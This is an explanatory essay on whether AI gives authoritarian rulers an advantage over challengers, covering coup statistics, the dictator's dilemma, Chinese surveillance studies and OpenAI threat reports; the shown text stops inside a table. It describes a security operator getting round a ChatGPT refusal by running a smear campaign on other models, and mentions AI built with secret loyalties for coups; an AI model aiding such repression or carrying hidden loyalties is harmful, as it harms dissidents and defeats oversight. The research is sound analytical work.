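# Whether access to AI gives authoritarian leaders an advantage over their opponents

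## How authoritarian rulers keep power, and what access to AI means

An authoritarian government is one whose citizens cannot remove their leader through a fair election or an independent court. Keeping such a leader in office takes a lot of reading, watching, writing and record-keeping, and artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of it. His opponents can buy or download much of the same technology. Some researchers expect AI to entrench authoritarian rulers, some expect it to mislead them, and others think the people trying to remove them stand to gain more. Here, *ruler* means the head of an authoritarian government or an elected leader who is dismantling the limits on his own power. A *challenger* is anyone who tries to remove or constrain a ruler, including a general in his cabinet or a student protester.

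### Revolt from below and removal from within

People often picture a dictator falling to a crowd in the capital's main square. In December 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in Timişoara, and the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. Within days soldiers had arrested, tried and shot him.

Most authoritarian leaders do not fall this way. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted 316 who lost office between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional procedure, and he could establish how 303 of them fell. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. The remaining 205, more than two-thirds of the 303, were removed by people inside the regime, whether from the inner circle, the government or the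 security forces. Svolik calls all 205 cases coups, a term that here covers Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 as well as military takeovers.

Insiders are a danger to dictators because no dictator has enough men and money to govern alone. He needs generals, party bosses and business families, and no court can enforce a bargain between him and them. The allies' only real protection against a ruler who takes more than his share is the threat to replace him, which gives him a reason to weaken them first. Svolik calls this standoff contested autocracy. A few rulers weaken their allies so much that none can credibly threaten them any longer, and their rule ends in other ways. Joseph Stalin died after a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi.

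Revolt has become more common since the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, extended Svolik's data to 2012 and found that revolts had risen from 4 percent of autocrats' exits to 12 percent, and to one in four in 2010–2012, the years of the Arab uprisings. Coups fell from about half of exits in the 1960s and 1970s to under a tenth in the decade before they wrote. These shares are not comparable with Svolik's two-thirds, because they count only seizures of power by the military and divide by all exits, including peaceful ones. Neither count treats a politburo's vote to remove its leader under its own rules as a coup. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by the same two political scientists, notes that military regimes made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but had since shrunk to under 10 percent.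 Some of the fall in coups may therefore reflect the decline of military regimes more than greater safety for rulers.

Most revolts also fail. *When Do Mass Protests Topple Autocrats?* (Carothers and Carrier, 2026) reviews the past ten years of mass protest against undemocratic governments. Governments crushed protests in Belarus, Myanmar, Venezuela, Tanzania and elsewhere, and twice in Iran. Protest forced some change in at least seven countries, usually the departure of one president. Bangladesh in 2024 was the only case in which it overturned the whole system of power in a substantially autocratic state. Carothers and Carrier attribute that outcome to crowds in the hundreds of thousands and to the breakup of the ruling system, as parts of the military, judiciary and bureaucracy distanced themselves from Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina. The army in Romania had also refused to keep using force.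 Crowds put pressure on the government in both countries, but the outcome depended on insiders, so a technology that only helped people assemble would not have been enough.

### The ruler's tools and their costs

Rulers meet both threats with repression, money and control of information. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) sets out all three in a single framework. Repression includes arrests, purges, deportation and killing. Rulers can buy support through public spending that convinces the population it is better off under the present regime, or through favours for members of the elite who might otherwise plot. Control of information covers propaganda and censorship. Censors can work without banning anything, by frightening people out of posting, making unwelcome material slow and tiresome to reach, or burying it under approved content.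 Surveillance makes all of this more efficient, because a ruler who knows which people are discontented can arrest or pay only those people.

In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue that the typical twentieth-century dictatorship ruled through fear, while many rulers now rely more on shaping what citizens believe. The change is far from complete. Carothers and Carrier put the number of protesters killed at well over 5,000 in Myanmar and in Iran, and possibly as many as 30,000 in Iran.

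Fear also deprives the ruler of information, because frightened people hide what they think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave this problem its usual name, the dictator's dilemma, in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), a chapter of his book on the political economy of dictatorship. His example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had, the delegates he invited to dinner begged him to sing and applauded loudly, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. A ruler who can command applause cannot find out whether people would have clapped anyway. Wintrobe (2001) later described the dilemma as the insecurity every dictator feels about how much support he really has, which more repression makes worse.

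Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned the idea into a small model, and the model complicates it. Take a ruler whom everyone gives a 30 percent chance of being popular. If he is popular, the public cheers. If he is not, the public may cheer all the same, and does so more often the more repressive the regime. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an unhappy public cheers one time in ten under a mild regime and nine times in ten under a harsh one. The chance that a ruler who hears cheering is really popular is then

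- 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10), or about 81 percent, under the mild regime;
- 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90), or about 32 percent, under the harsh one.

Under a harsh regime, the ruler learns almost nothing from the public's cheering. He can send out the security forces, which is expensive and may be unnecessary, or hold them back and risk a revolt he could have stopped.

Wintrobe's version of the dilemma leaves out the opposition, which sees the same public support for the ruler and is just as unsure whether it is genuine. Gehlbach and colleagues include the opposition in their model. Where repression is mild, the opposition believes the support is real and stays at home, so the ruler has no dilemma. Where repression is very harsh, he is already paying the security forces and mobilises them however much support he sees. The dilemma arises between these extremes, when the ruler is unlikely to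 be popular to begin with. He gambles that the support is genuine and does not mobilise, while the opposition gambles that it is false and protests. Gehlbach and colleagues read Ceauşescu's end as a case where the ruler lost this gamble. However, their model assumes that a ruler who mobilises always survives. On Svolik's account, Ceauşescu did order his forces to disperse the crowd and lost power after the army stopped obeying, which is a different failure from not knowing what Romanians thought of him.

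Rulers need people to operate every tool they use to keep power, and their ablest subordinates are also the best placed to overthrow them. A general who can win a war can probably also run a coup, so a ruler may have to give up some competence to get loyalty. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. Gehlbach credits the first formal model of it to Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, in "Dictators and Their Viziers". In that model, a competent vizier is better at judging when betrayal will succeed, so a weak ruler is better off hiring a less competent one, even though decisions get worse. In a later model, from *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, the problem reinforces itself. Repression lowers the immediate threat but raises what the ruler stands to lose later, so he gives loyalty even more weight, and better-informed subordinates have no chance to stop a disastrous policy.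 The paper's examples include Saddam Hussein's attack on Kuwait. Part of the excitement about AI in this field comes from the claim that software could do an able subordinate's work without having his ambitions.

### Who the challengers are

Challengers differ in what they could do with AI and in how safely they could use it. A palace rival, such as a general, a minister or a security chief, works inside the state and may have access to its files and software. He needs a few accomplices and complete secrecy, and the ruler has strong reason to watch him more closely than anyone else.

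Organised opposition means parties, unions and civic groups with leaders and members. Most of the failed protest waves in Carothers and Carrier's review had some structure from these groups, and governments still suppressed them. Organised groups can divide up work and share equipment, but the police usually know who their leaders are. In Iran and Thailand, large protests by the unorganised public grew suddenly and without leaders. The police had no headquarters to raid, but the protesters had nobody to plan, negotiate or buy computers for them.

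Exiles can open accounts with foreign technology companies under their own names and write what they like. But they cannot gather in protest at home, and the government may punish relatives who stayed behind for what the exiles publish.

Rival states are the only challengers that may have better AI than the ruler, because they have armies, budgets and in some cases their own AI developers. It is less clear that they can use this advantage to remove him. When the United States began military strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, President Donald Trump called on Iranians to rise up and overthrow their government. Carothers and Carrier recall a similar American appeal to Iraqis in 1991, after the US had defeated Saddam Hussein's army, and no successful uprising followed.

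### What it means to have access to AI

An AI assistant is a general-purpose system built on a large language model, which is software trained on huge quantities of text to produce and analyse language. It can answer questions, draft documents, go through files and carry out multi-step tasks. There are different levels of access to AI, so two people who both "have AI" may have very different things.

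| Form of access | What the user gets | Who can watch or cut off the use |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | A company's assistant through a website or app, with the company's restrictions | The company; a government that blocks the site or seizes the phone |
| Paid programmatic use | The company's model, which the user's own software can call thousands of times a day | The company, which also has the payment details |
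| Open-weight model run privately | A model whose trained parameters the developer has published, on the user's own machines | Anyone who gains entry to the machines |
| Model retrained for one's own purposes | The same, with further training on the user's files and perhaps without the original restrictions | Anyone who gains entry to the machines, and the staff who retrain it |
| Exclusive use of a frontier model | One of the most capable models in existence, which nobody else can use | The people who build and maintain it |

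Higher rungs give more control over the model, but below the last rung they do not always give a better model. An exile with a subscription may have a stronger assistant than a ministry that insists on running an open-weight model on its own servers. But the exile's supplier can read the requests and close the account. So an *access asymmetry*, a difference between two sides in the AI they can use, has several parts: how capable the model is, what its developer forbids, how much computing power is behind it, and how dangerous it is to be caught using it.

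The highest level of access differs from the others because only one side has it, so access cannot be equal. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes what a small group with exclusive access might do. The group could replace strikers, and even its own supporters, with AI workers. It could also build AI systems with a secret loyalty to one person, which outsiders would struggle to detect. No ruler is known to have done either.

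Much of the evidence on AI and authoritarian rule concerns an older technology, which does one narrow job. Face recognition matches a camera image against a database; predictive policing assigns people a risk score. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the peace research institute in Oslo, names these two, along with movement tracking, as tools that have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. Its main case is Xinjiang, where the Chinese state combines biometric data, phone tracking and risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems in detail:

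- licence-plate readers in the United States
- face-recognition vans in Britain
- SlimmeCheck in the Netherlands
- Lavender in Israel
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China
- Sfera in Russia

None of the six is a general-purpose assistant, partly because Sania and colleagues included only cases that involved surveillance, predictive policing or information control and had public documentation in English. Governments may well be using assistants in ways that nobody has documented yet.

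The older systems almost inevitably favour the state. A face-recognition network is of little use without thousands of cameras, an identity database and police to act on a match, and protesters have none of these. The network saves the ruler labour. In a 2020 article excerpted by CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Joseph Wright pointed out that a regime does not have to pay software to read people's messages or follow their movements. An AI assistant saves labour too, but companies sell it to anyone with a phone and a bank card, including the ruler's opponents. Findings from Xinjiang are therefore good evidence of what a state can do with tools that only states have, but much weaker evidence about AI assistants, which both sides can use.

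### Absolute gain and relative advantage

A tool that is useful to a ruler may not make him safer if his opponents can use it too. Suppose a ruler allows elections that he could in principle lose. His party sends personal letters to 20,000 undecided voters a month, and the opposition sends them to 10,000. Both then adopt an AI assistant and triple their output, to 60,000 and 30,000. Each side has made an absolute gain, because it can do far more than before. But if voters are swayed by how much they hear from one side compared with the other, neither side has gained a *relative advantage*, meaning a better chance of winning, because the ratio is still two to one.

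If the ruler's party instead quadruples its letters while the opposition, using a cheaper and more restricted service, only doubles its own, the opposition goes from being outnumbered two to one to being outnumbered four to one. It is still sending 20,000 letters, twice as many as before, so an observer who looked only at the opposition would conclude that AI had helped it greatly. This calculation assumes that only the ratio of letters matters. Economists use formulas called contest functions to turn two sides' strengths into their chances of winning, and under a different formula, tripling both sides' letters could change the odds.

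## The case that AI strengthens the ruler

By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had almost 100,000 regular employees and an estimated 500,000 to two million informants in a country of about 16 million people. That was one full-time employee for every 160 inhabitants and, on the highest estimate, one informant for every eight. *The Digital Dictators* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020), an early statement of the view that new technology favours dictators, uses the Stasi as its point of comparison. It argues that AI lets a government watch more people, with less labour and less obtrusively. Once citizens assume that someone is reading their messages, they become careful, and the regime gets much of the effect of repression without using force.

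Feldstein and Joshi (2026) update the argument in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, the introduction to a collection from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They say AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency. Security officers can go through private messages, social media posts, bank records, phone locations, drone footage and biometric readings much faster than they could by hand. Advanced models are also getting cheaper to run, so governments with little money or expertise can now do what only a few repressive states, led by China, were doing in 2021. These gains may not give leaders an advantage over their opponents, because Feldstein and Joshi say the same tools also help activists.

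Even if both sides soon have the same AI, there is good reason to expect the ruler to gain more from it. AI is most useful to someone who already has data to feed into it and the power to act on the results. A government holds identity records, tax files, travel bookings and camera footage, and it employs police who can go to people's homes. It usually also controls television channels and social media accounts that people already follow. An opposition party with the same model has almost none of these resources.

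### From a database to an arrest

A security service gains a good deal by joining records that different offices used to keep separately. China's Ministry of Public Security proposed such a system, the Golden Shield Project, in 1998, long before modern AI. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, describes how it works locally. A population database holds each resident's photograph, identity number, address and household. It exchanges data with similar databases across the country and with a list of people the police consider a threat to stability. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports read identity cards. When a petitioner on the list (someone with a complaint to take to higher authorities) books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip.

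The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang goes much further. According to Sania and colleagues, it takes in biometric data, phone tracking, medical and utility records, and a database of second-hand cars. The police would learn little from any one of these records, but they can combine them to see where a person sleeps, whom he calls and whether he has started using more electricity.

Face recognition lets police look for people wherever there is a camera, not only where people must show a card. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 contract in which a city police department in Heilongjiang, in north-east China, ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. Moscow presented its system, Sfera, as a modern way to pay metro fares. Sania and colleagues found that Sfera draws on passport and public-service databases, and that its developers trained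 it partly on data from an app for exposing people's private details. By 2022 police had detained 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them. Many earlier protesters also reported that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest had begun. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data does not restrict any of this, because it exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement.

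Facial recognition is harder for an organiser to evade than tracking through her phone or online name, which she can change more easily than her face. Arrests before a holiday hurt an opposition more than arrests after a march, because the people detained would have brought others out to protest.

Reading what people write used to be harder to automate than recognising them. The Golden Shield's internet tools search for keywords, which misses slang and irony and turns up many harmless posts. A language model can sort messages by meaning, in many languages, and summarise the ones that matter. Suppose a service intercepts ten million messages a day and an officer can read 2,000 in a shift. Reading everything would take 5,000 officers. If a model passes on only one message in a thousand, five officers can read them all. This helps only if the model picks the right messages, and it will miss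 some that matter and pass on some that don't. IT Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI, an American company, had found people linked to Chinese government entities using its ChatGPT assistant for work that included profiling.

Once a state has collected data, it must decide whom to question or detain, and the documented systems for doing this are crude. The platform in Xinjiang gathers its data with advanced computer vision, but Sania and colleagues report that simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, determine detentions. The grounds for suspicion include changes in a person's facial expression. Officials can also enter a report on someone who donates to a mosque or preaches without authorisation, and the cameras that feed the platform run algorithms meant to detect Uyghurs. Israel's Lavender, which recommends people in Gaza as military targets, misidentified about 10 percent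 of those it recommended. Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on a recommendation, checking that the target was male. Lavender is a military system, so it is weak evidence of how a ruler handles opponents at home, but it shows how cursory human review can become when a machine supplies the names.

Sania and colleagues conclude that AI can serve authoritarian ends without being very capable. This supports the view that rulers gain from AI, because they do not have to wait for better models or get access to the best ones. It also limits what better models are likely to add. A government content to detain people under a crude rule has little need for an AI assistant that can read each file carefully.

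### One operator's ChatGPT account

OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, gives a rare view of how a security service uses AI assistants, though it comes from a single user. OpenAI had banned the user's account and linked it to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit periodic status reports on "cyber special operations", their term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. OpenAI learned about the campaigns from these requests, but the campaigns themselves seem to have run on other tools.

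In mid-October 2025 the user wanted more than editing. The Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister later that month, had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit her, with six elements:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about her
- attacking her stance on immigration, with complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents
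- using fake accounts and recruited local users to stir up anger over the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- stoking resentment of American tariffs, to draw attention away from China
- spreading cheerful comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused, and the user dropped the subject. At the end of October the same user asked it to polish a status report that described the operation as already under way. The report covered the first five elements, left out Inner Mongolia, and claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support. It also named a hashtag, Japanese for "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators found the hashtag in small quantities on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October, next to memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the tariffs.

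What the operators used instead of ChatGPT is less certain than some of the coverage suggests. The Week's *China could be co-opting ChatGPT to suppress dissidents* quotes the news site Axios, which thought the campaign had gone ahead "likely using locally hosted Chinese AI models". OpenAI says only that it appears to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. There are signs of another model. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and OpenAI does not believe its own models made them. In a separate monthly report, the user wrote that teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. It is also possible that a few people wrote the plan themselves. In either case, the refusal delayed the operators by about two weeks at most.

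Much of the user's other paperwork concerned exiles. The reports refer to more than 100 tactics, and OpenAI matched several of them to traces online. Operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a rumour in 2023. Operators also claimed to have provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. By late November 2025, X had restricted his account, and a search for his name returned impostor accounts instead of his own. The operators described a website that published private information about more than 20 dissidents, and OpenAI had already exposed a site with the same unusual name in its logo.

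Some of the work took place offline. According to the user, Chinese operators once posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. They also forged documents from an American county court to persuade a social media company to take something down, but did not complete the attempt. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed the posters and shared the pictures online. Police who cannot reach an exile directly can still target her reputation, accounts and family.

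One report put the number of operators in the user's province at 300, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. AI helped them with monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal documents, but people still did the impersonating and put up the posters. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI lets a ruler shrink his security service, but better evidence that AI makes each operator more productive and that translation in particular makes it easier to pursue targets abroad. Operators are also trying to automate more of the routine work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a set of accounts, some with invented American and Chinese-immigrant identities, whose operators asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms and manage interactions on them.

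The Takaichi campaign reached almost nobody. By 28 November, none of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user admitted that the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. In the wider programme, the user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, under 0.3 percent, drew more than 300 shares or comments. The harassment may have worked better than the propaganda, since it can frighten an exile into silence without reaching a wide audience. The user's reports mention dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up altogether.

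All of this comes from one account. An officer reporting to superiors has reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, especially as it promotes what it calls "democratic AI". Still, the rare hashtags and matching dates are hard to explain unless much of the story is true.

A Russian case in the same OpenAI report helps explain why the propaganda failed. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network with some 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, generated seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. An account with more than 600,000 followers drew over 150,000 views for its tweet, while one with 827 followers drew 57. OpenAI suggests that the audience came from the account and had little to do with the AI. This is plausible, though six tweets with different wording are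 too few to prove it. If it is right, AI-generated text is most useful to people who already have followers. At home that is often the ruler, who has state television and loyal influencers. Abroad, he may have to build an audience from nothing like anyone else, as the operators in China discovered.

### Why the repression scores do not settle it

If AI helps rulers as much as these cases suggest, repression should be growing, and by Carnegie's figures it is. Feldstein and Joshi report a score for each country's digital repression, which covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation. In 2021, 86 countries scored above the mean of 0.12. In 2025, 91 did, and the mean had risen to 0.16. China, Russia, North Korea, Turkmenistan and Myanmar all became more repressive. So did some countries that had scored low, including the United States, Argentina and Italy. Feldstein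 and Joshi have no doubt that AI was a big factor.

The number of countries above the mean is a poor guide even to whether repression grew. If four countries score 1, 1, 1 and 5 in one year and 1, 1, 3 and 3 in the next, the mean is 2 both times, yet the number of countries above it doubles. The rise in the mean is better evidence that things got worse, but it does not show why. A government can shut down the internet or block a newspaper without any AI, and either would count. Myanmar's generals also seized power in February 2021 and Russia invaded Ukraine a year later, and both governments would have become more repressive even with the technology of 2010. The causation may also run the other way, since a ruler who has decided to repress more will look for tools to do it.

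Ideally, researchers would separate these explanations by comparing places that are alike except that some got the technology earlier. Two studies have come fairly close to this because China has bought surveillance systems prefecture by prefecture and county by county.

### What happened where Chinese police bought the technology

Beraja and colleagues studied Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province. They took 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts for those with 7,837 firms that make face-recognition software. Police and other public security bodies signed 28,023 of these contracts. The researchers asked whether unrest leads the police to buy the software and whether the software reduces unrest.

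The evidence is fairly clear that police buy more face recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something varies), police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the following quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. The face recognition estimate compares each prefecture with itself over time and allows for changes that affected the whole country. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

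Whether the purchases worked is harder to establish. Places with a lot of unrest buy a lot of software, so a simple comparison could make the software look as if it caused the trouble. Beraja and colleagues got round this with the weather. Some conditions make unrest more likely, because they cause hardship or because they make it easier for people to gather, and no police force can change them by signing a contract. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors from 18 weather measures, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The researchers could then ask whether weather that usually brings people out did so less in prefectures where the police already owned more face recognition. If we leave out one tiny term, their basic estimate is

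change in unrest = (0.92 − 0.23 × A) × W

where W is how far the weather favours unrest and A is the amount of face recognition the police have already bought, both in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with an average amount, A is zero, and a one-unit rise in W raises unrest by 0.92. With one standard deviation more software the rise is 0.69, a quarter less.

Cameras alone did not change the effect of weather on unrest, but where the police had bought both cameras and software, that effect fell by half or more. This fits the argument that AI is most useful to whoever owns the equipment it works with. In the same estimates, though, prefectures with more of both had somewhat more unrest in average weather, so the technology seems to have reduced unrest in the worst periods without making these places quieter in general.

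Prefectures that buy police software may differ from others in other ways, such as having more competent officials. Beraja and colleagues checked for this. Face recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest, and neither did a history of past unrest. The result also held when they accounted for police hiring, which tended to fall in the year after a purchase, while desk officers made up more of the new recruits. These checks make the finding more credible, though the police still chose when to buy. The basic estimate is also not very precise. It meets only the looser of the usual standards for statistical significance, though the statistical evidence is stronger when the calculation accounts for population.

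Only about a quarter of the episodes that the study counts as unrest were protests. The rest were demands, for example for aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as a threat to boycott. The pattern held for each type. But less unrest in a prefecture doesn't show that the ruler is safer, especially since most fallen dictators lost power to people inside the regime. Beraja and colleagues say that they do not take AI to be the main source of China's political stability, at least not yet.

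Xu expects a government to make more arrests and provide less welfare as its surveillance improves. Citizens hide their opinions from a repressive state, so a ruler who cannot tell determined opponents from people who merely grumble has to buy off everyone, through welfare, schools and other public goods. This never satisfies the determined opponents, but it keeps the grumblers at home, and a protest usually needs both. Once surveillance can identify the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper than buying off everyone.

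He tested this on the Golden Shield, which reached different counties at different times. He used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose political arrests rise from two to five in counties that get the system and from two to three in counties that do not. The system's estimated effect is then two arrests, the rise of three minus the rise of one that happened without it. This estimate is valid only if arrests in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the system.

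To study spending, Xu used the budgets of about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. Around 40 prefectures had completed the first phase of the Golden Shield surveillance project by 2005, and the other 280 or so finished later. To study arrests, he took 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017 from the political prisoner database of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body. He compared these with the arrival of street cameras in about 660 counties and city districts between 2008 and 2012. As he expected, counties where surveillance arrived spent more on public security and detained more activists, and they spent less on welfare, agriculture and other public goods. The central government had paid for most of the Golden Shield, so the rise in local security spending does not just reflect the cost of the equipment.

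Both of Xu's measures of repression are rough. Security budgets also pay for ordinary policing, and prisoner lists miss people whom nobody reported. Detentions were few and very unevenly spread, averaging about 1.5 per county over 12 years, with 256 in one county. A rise in arrests also doesn't prove that the police caught the right people. Xu concludes that citizens lose services and gain nothing from the state's better knowledge of them. For the contest between a ruler and his opponents, it matters more that staying in power costs less, because money that used to buy goodwill can go to the police or to projects that advance an official's career.

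Neither study provides much evidence about AI assistants, because Xu's data end in 2017 and Beraja and colleagues' data end in 2020, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Both studies also concern equipment that no opposition movement could own.

In an experiment reported in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (2023), Xu gave students in two regions of China different information about surveillance, and found that digital surveillance damaged their trust in one another less than surveillance by people did. Being recorded by a camera is not a betrayal in the way that being informed on by a neighbour is, and this may be one reason governments can expand digital surveillance with so little resistance. The effect on behaviour may not last, however. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that constant monitoring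 makes people follow everyday rules more closely at first, but that they relax once they get used to it and reconsider how likely punishment is. If so, rulers who rely on self-censorship, as Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright describe, would have to keep making arrests to remind people of the risk.

### Ready-made systems and aspiring autocrats

China is where rulers have tried hardest to control people with AI, and PRIO finds the results there ambiguous. The China Dissent Monitor, which records public protest, has counted a rising number of incidents while digital control has tightened. This is consistent with Beraja and colleagues' findings, because surveillance can keep protest below what it would otherwise have been even as protest increases. PRIO accepts that this is probably happening to some extent. Still, the increase makes it hard to argue that AI has solved the ruler's problem of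 controlling dissent.

PRIO expects AI to have a larger effect outside China. China spent decades building its system, adding digital tools to neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations that already reached into everyday life. A government without any of this could not have copied it from scratch, but it can now buy important parts ready-made, usually as a "safe city" package of cameras, face recognition and software. Such a package adds a little to what an established autocracy can already do to watch its citizens, but it gives a leader who is still dismantling the limits on his power an ability he did not have.

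The supply of such AI is growing. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms were about three times as likely to start exporting after police in a prefecture with unrest gave them a first contract. These contracts also led the firms to write more software for both businesses and the state. A government that buys AI to suppress protest therefore helps build an industry that sells to other governments. However, the researchers could trace only 176 export deals among all 7,837 firms.

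Buyers range from dictatorships to democracies. PRIO lists Myanmar's military junta, Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia as interested in these tools. Uganda's government used face recognition from the Chinese company Huawei against people who had joined anti-government protests, according to an article by the journalist Stephen Kafeero summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). Officials were also looking at ways to connect the system with the tax authorities and the immigration department, the same kind of record-linking that made the Chinese systems powerful.

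PRIO's claim is plausible, but it rests on examples and reasoning about costs, and the Chinese evidence gives some grounds for doubt. Cheung (2024) interviewed the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues in his book *The Sentinel State* that control in China depends less on face recognition and satellite tracking than on the people who carry out surveillance, whom an exporter can't supply. If Pei is right, a government that buys the package will be able to identify protesters much more easily, but may still lack the local officials who would talk them out of going or notice that they had left home. The package would help most where the police are already numerous and loyal, and would help a weak state with an ambitious leader less than PRIO expects.

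An elected leader may not need to import surveillance equipment, because his own country may have installed it before he took office. Sania and colleagues chose six systems from different kinds of regime, and four come from countries they list as democracies. FlockSafety, an American company, runs licence-plate cameras in over 6,000 cities. Its local customers, including businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens, own the data, and informal sharing arrangements let federal agencies get round state laws. No single office could switch the network off. In Britain, 13 local police forces use face-recognition vans. They have wide discretion over when to use them, and no dedicated law limits them. These systems don't make either country authoritarian. Sania and colleagues looked for features that could help an authoritarian and left those that might stop him for later work, so we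 cannot tell from their study which would prevail.

Oversight did work for one of the six systems, SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam's system for detecting welfare fraud. Its developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag innocent applicants if they were not Dutch citizens, and city officials shut it down after a series of audits for bias. No government has formally dismantled any of the other five, although Israel has reportedly stopped using Lavender. PRIO warns that a face-recognition network becomes harder to remove once it is tied into a national identity database, whoever is in power by then. A leader who wants to keep such a network could also remove the auditors.

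## The case that AI misleads the ruler

Surveillance gives a ruler names, scores and forecasts, which may leave him worse off if they are wrong and he trusts them. Some political scientists think this is likely. AI systems learn from what people say and do, but people who fear a ruler hide their true opinion of him, so the data his AI depends on is distorted. Even with good data, a system that searches millions of people for a few dangerous ones will make many mistakes.

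### The calibration dilemma

A system that scores people for political risk needs a threshold, the score above which officials treat someone as a threat. Lowering the threshold means the system misses fewer real opponents (*false negatives*) but flags more innocent people (*false positives*). *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. False positives create grievances and overload the police with useless leads, while false negatives let opponents organise unnoticed.

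Security services do adjust such settings by hand. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites an analysis of leaked documents about the internet surveillance systems that China exports. AI in these systems flags users or traffic patterns as suspicious, and human analysts review the alerts, change the system's sensitivity and decide what to do.

The choice is hardest when real threats are rare. Suppose a million people include ten real threats, and a test is 99 percent accurate both ways: it flags 99 percent of the threats and clears 99 percent of everyone else. Then

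- threats found = 10 × 0.99, or about 10;
- innocent people flagged = 999,990 × 0.01, or about 10,000;
- chance that a flagged person is a threat = 9.9 / (9.9 + 10,000), or about 0.1 percent.

The test has found almost every threat, but the police still have to pick out the ten real threats from the some 10,000 people it flagged. If each file takes one investigator a day, 40 investigators will need a working year to check them all. If the police instead arrest everyone on the list, they give about a thousand other people a grievance for every opponent they remove.

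Anastasopoulos and Lian say no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. But the result depends on an assumed error rate, and a better system could have a lower one.

### How far better AI could help

Moving a system's threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but a better system can reduce both. If only one innocent person in 10,000 sets off the test, false alarms among the million fall from 10,000 to about 100. Even if the stricter test found only half of the real threats, the police would have a list of about 105 names, five of them real threats. One investigator could check everyone on that list in five months.

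The result also depends on what share of people count as threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian use one in 100,000 in one example and one in 10,000 in another. Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview with two scholars of Chinese censorship, supposes that one person in 100 is a dissident. The table shows how the result changes with this share for a test that finds 99 percent of threats.

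| Real threats per million people | Innocent people flagged, at 1 in 100 | Share of flags that are correct | Innocent people flagged, at 1 in 10,000 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
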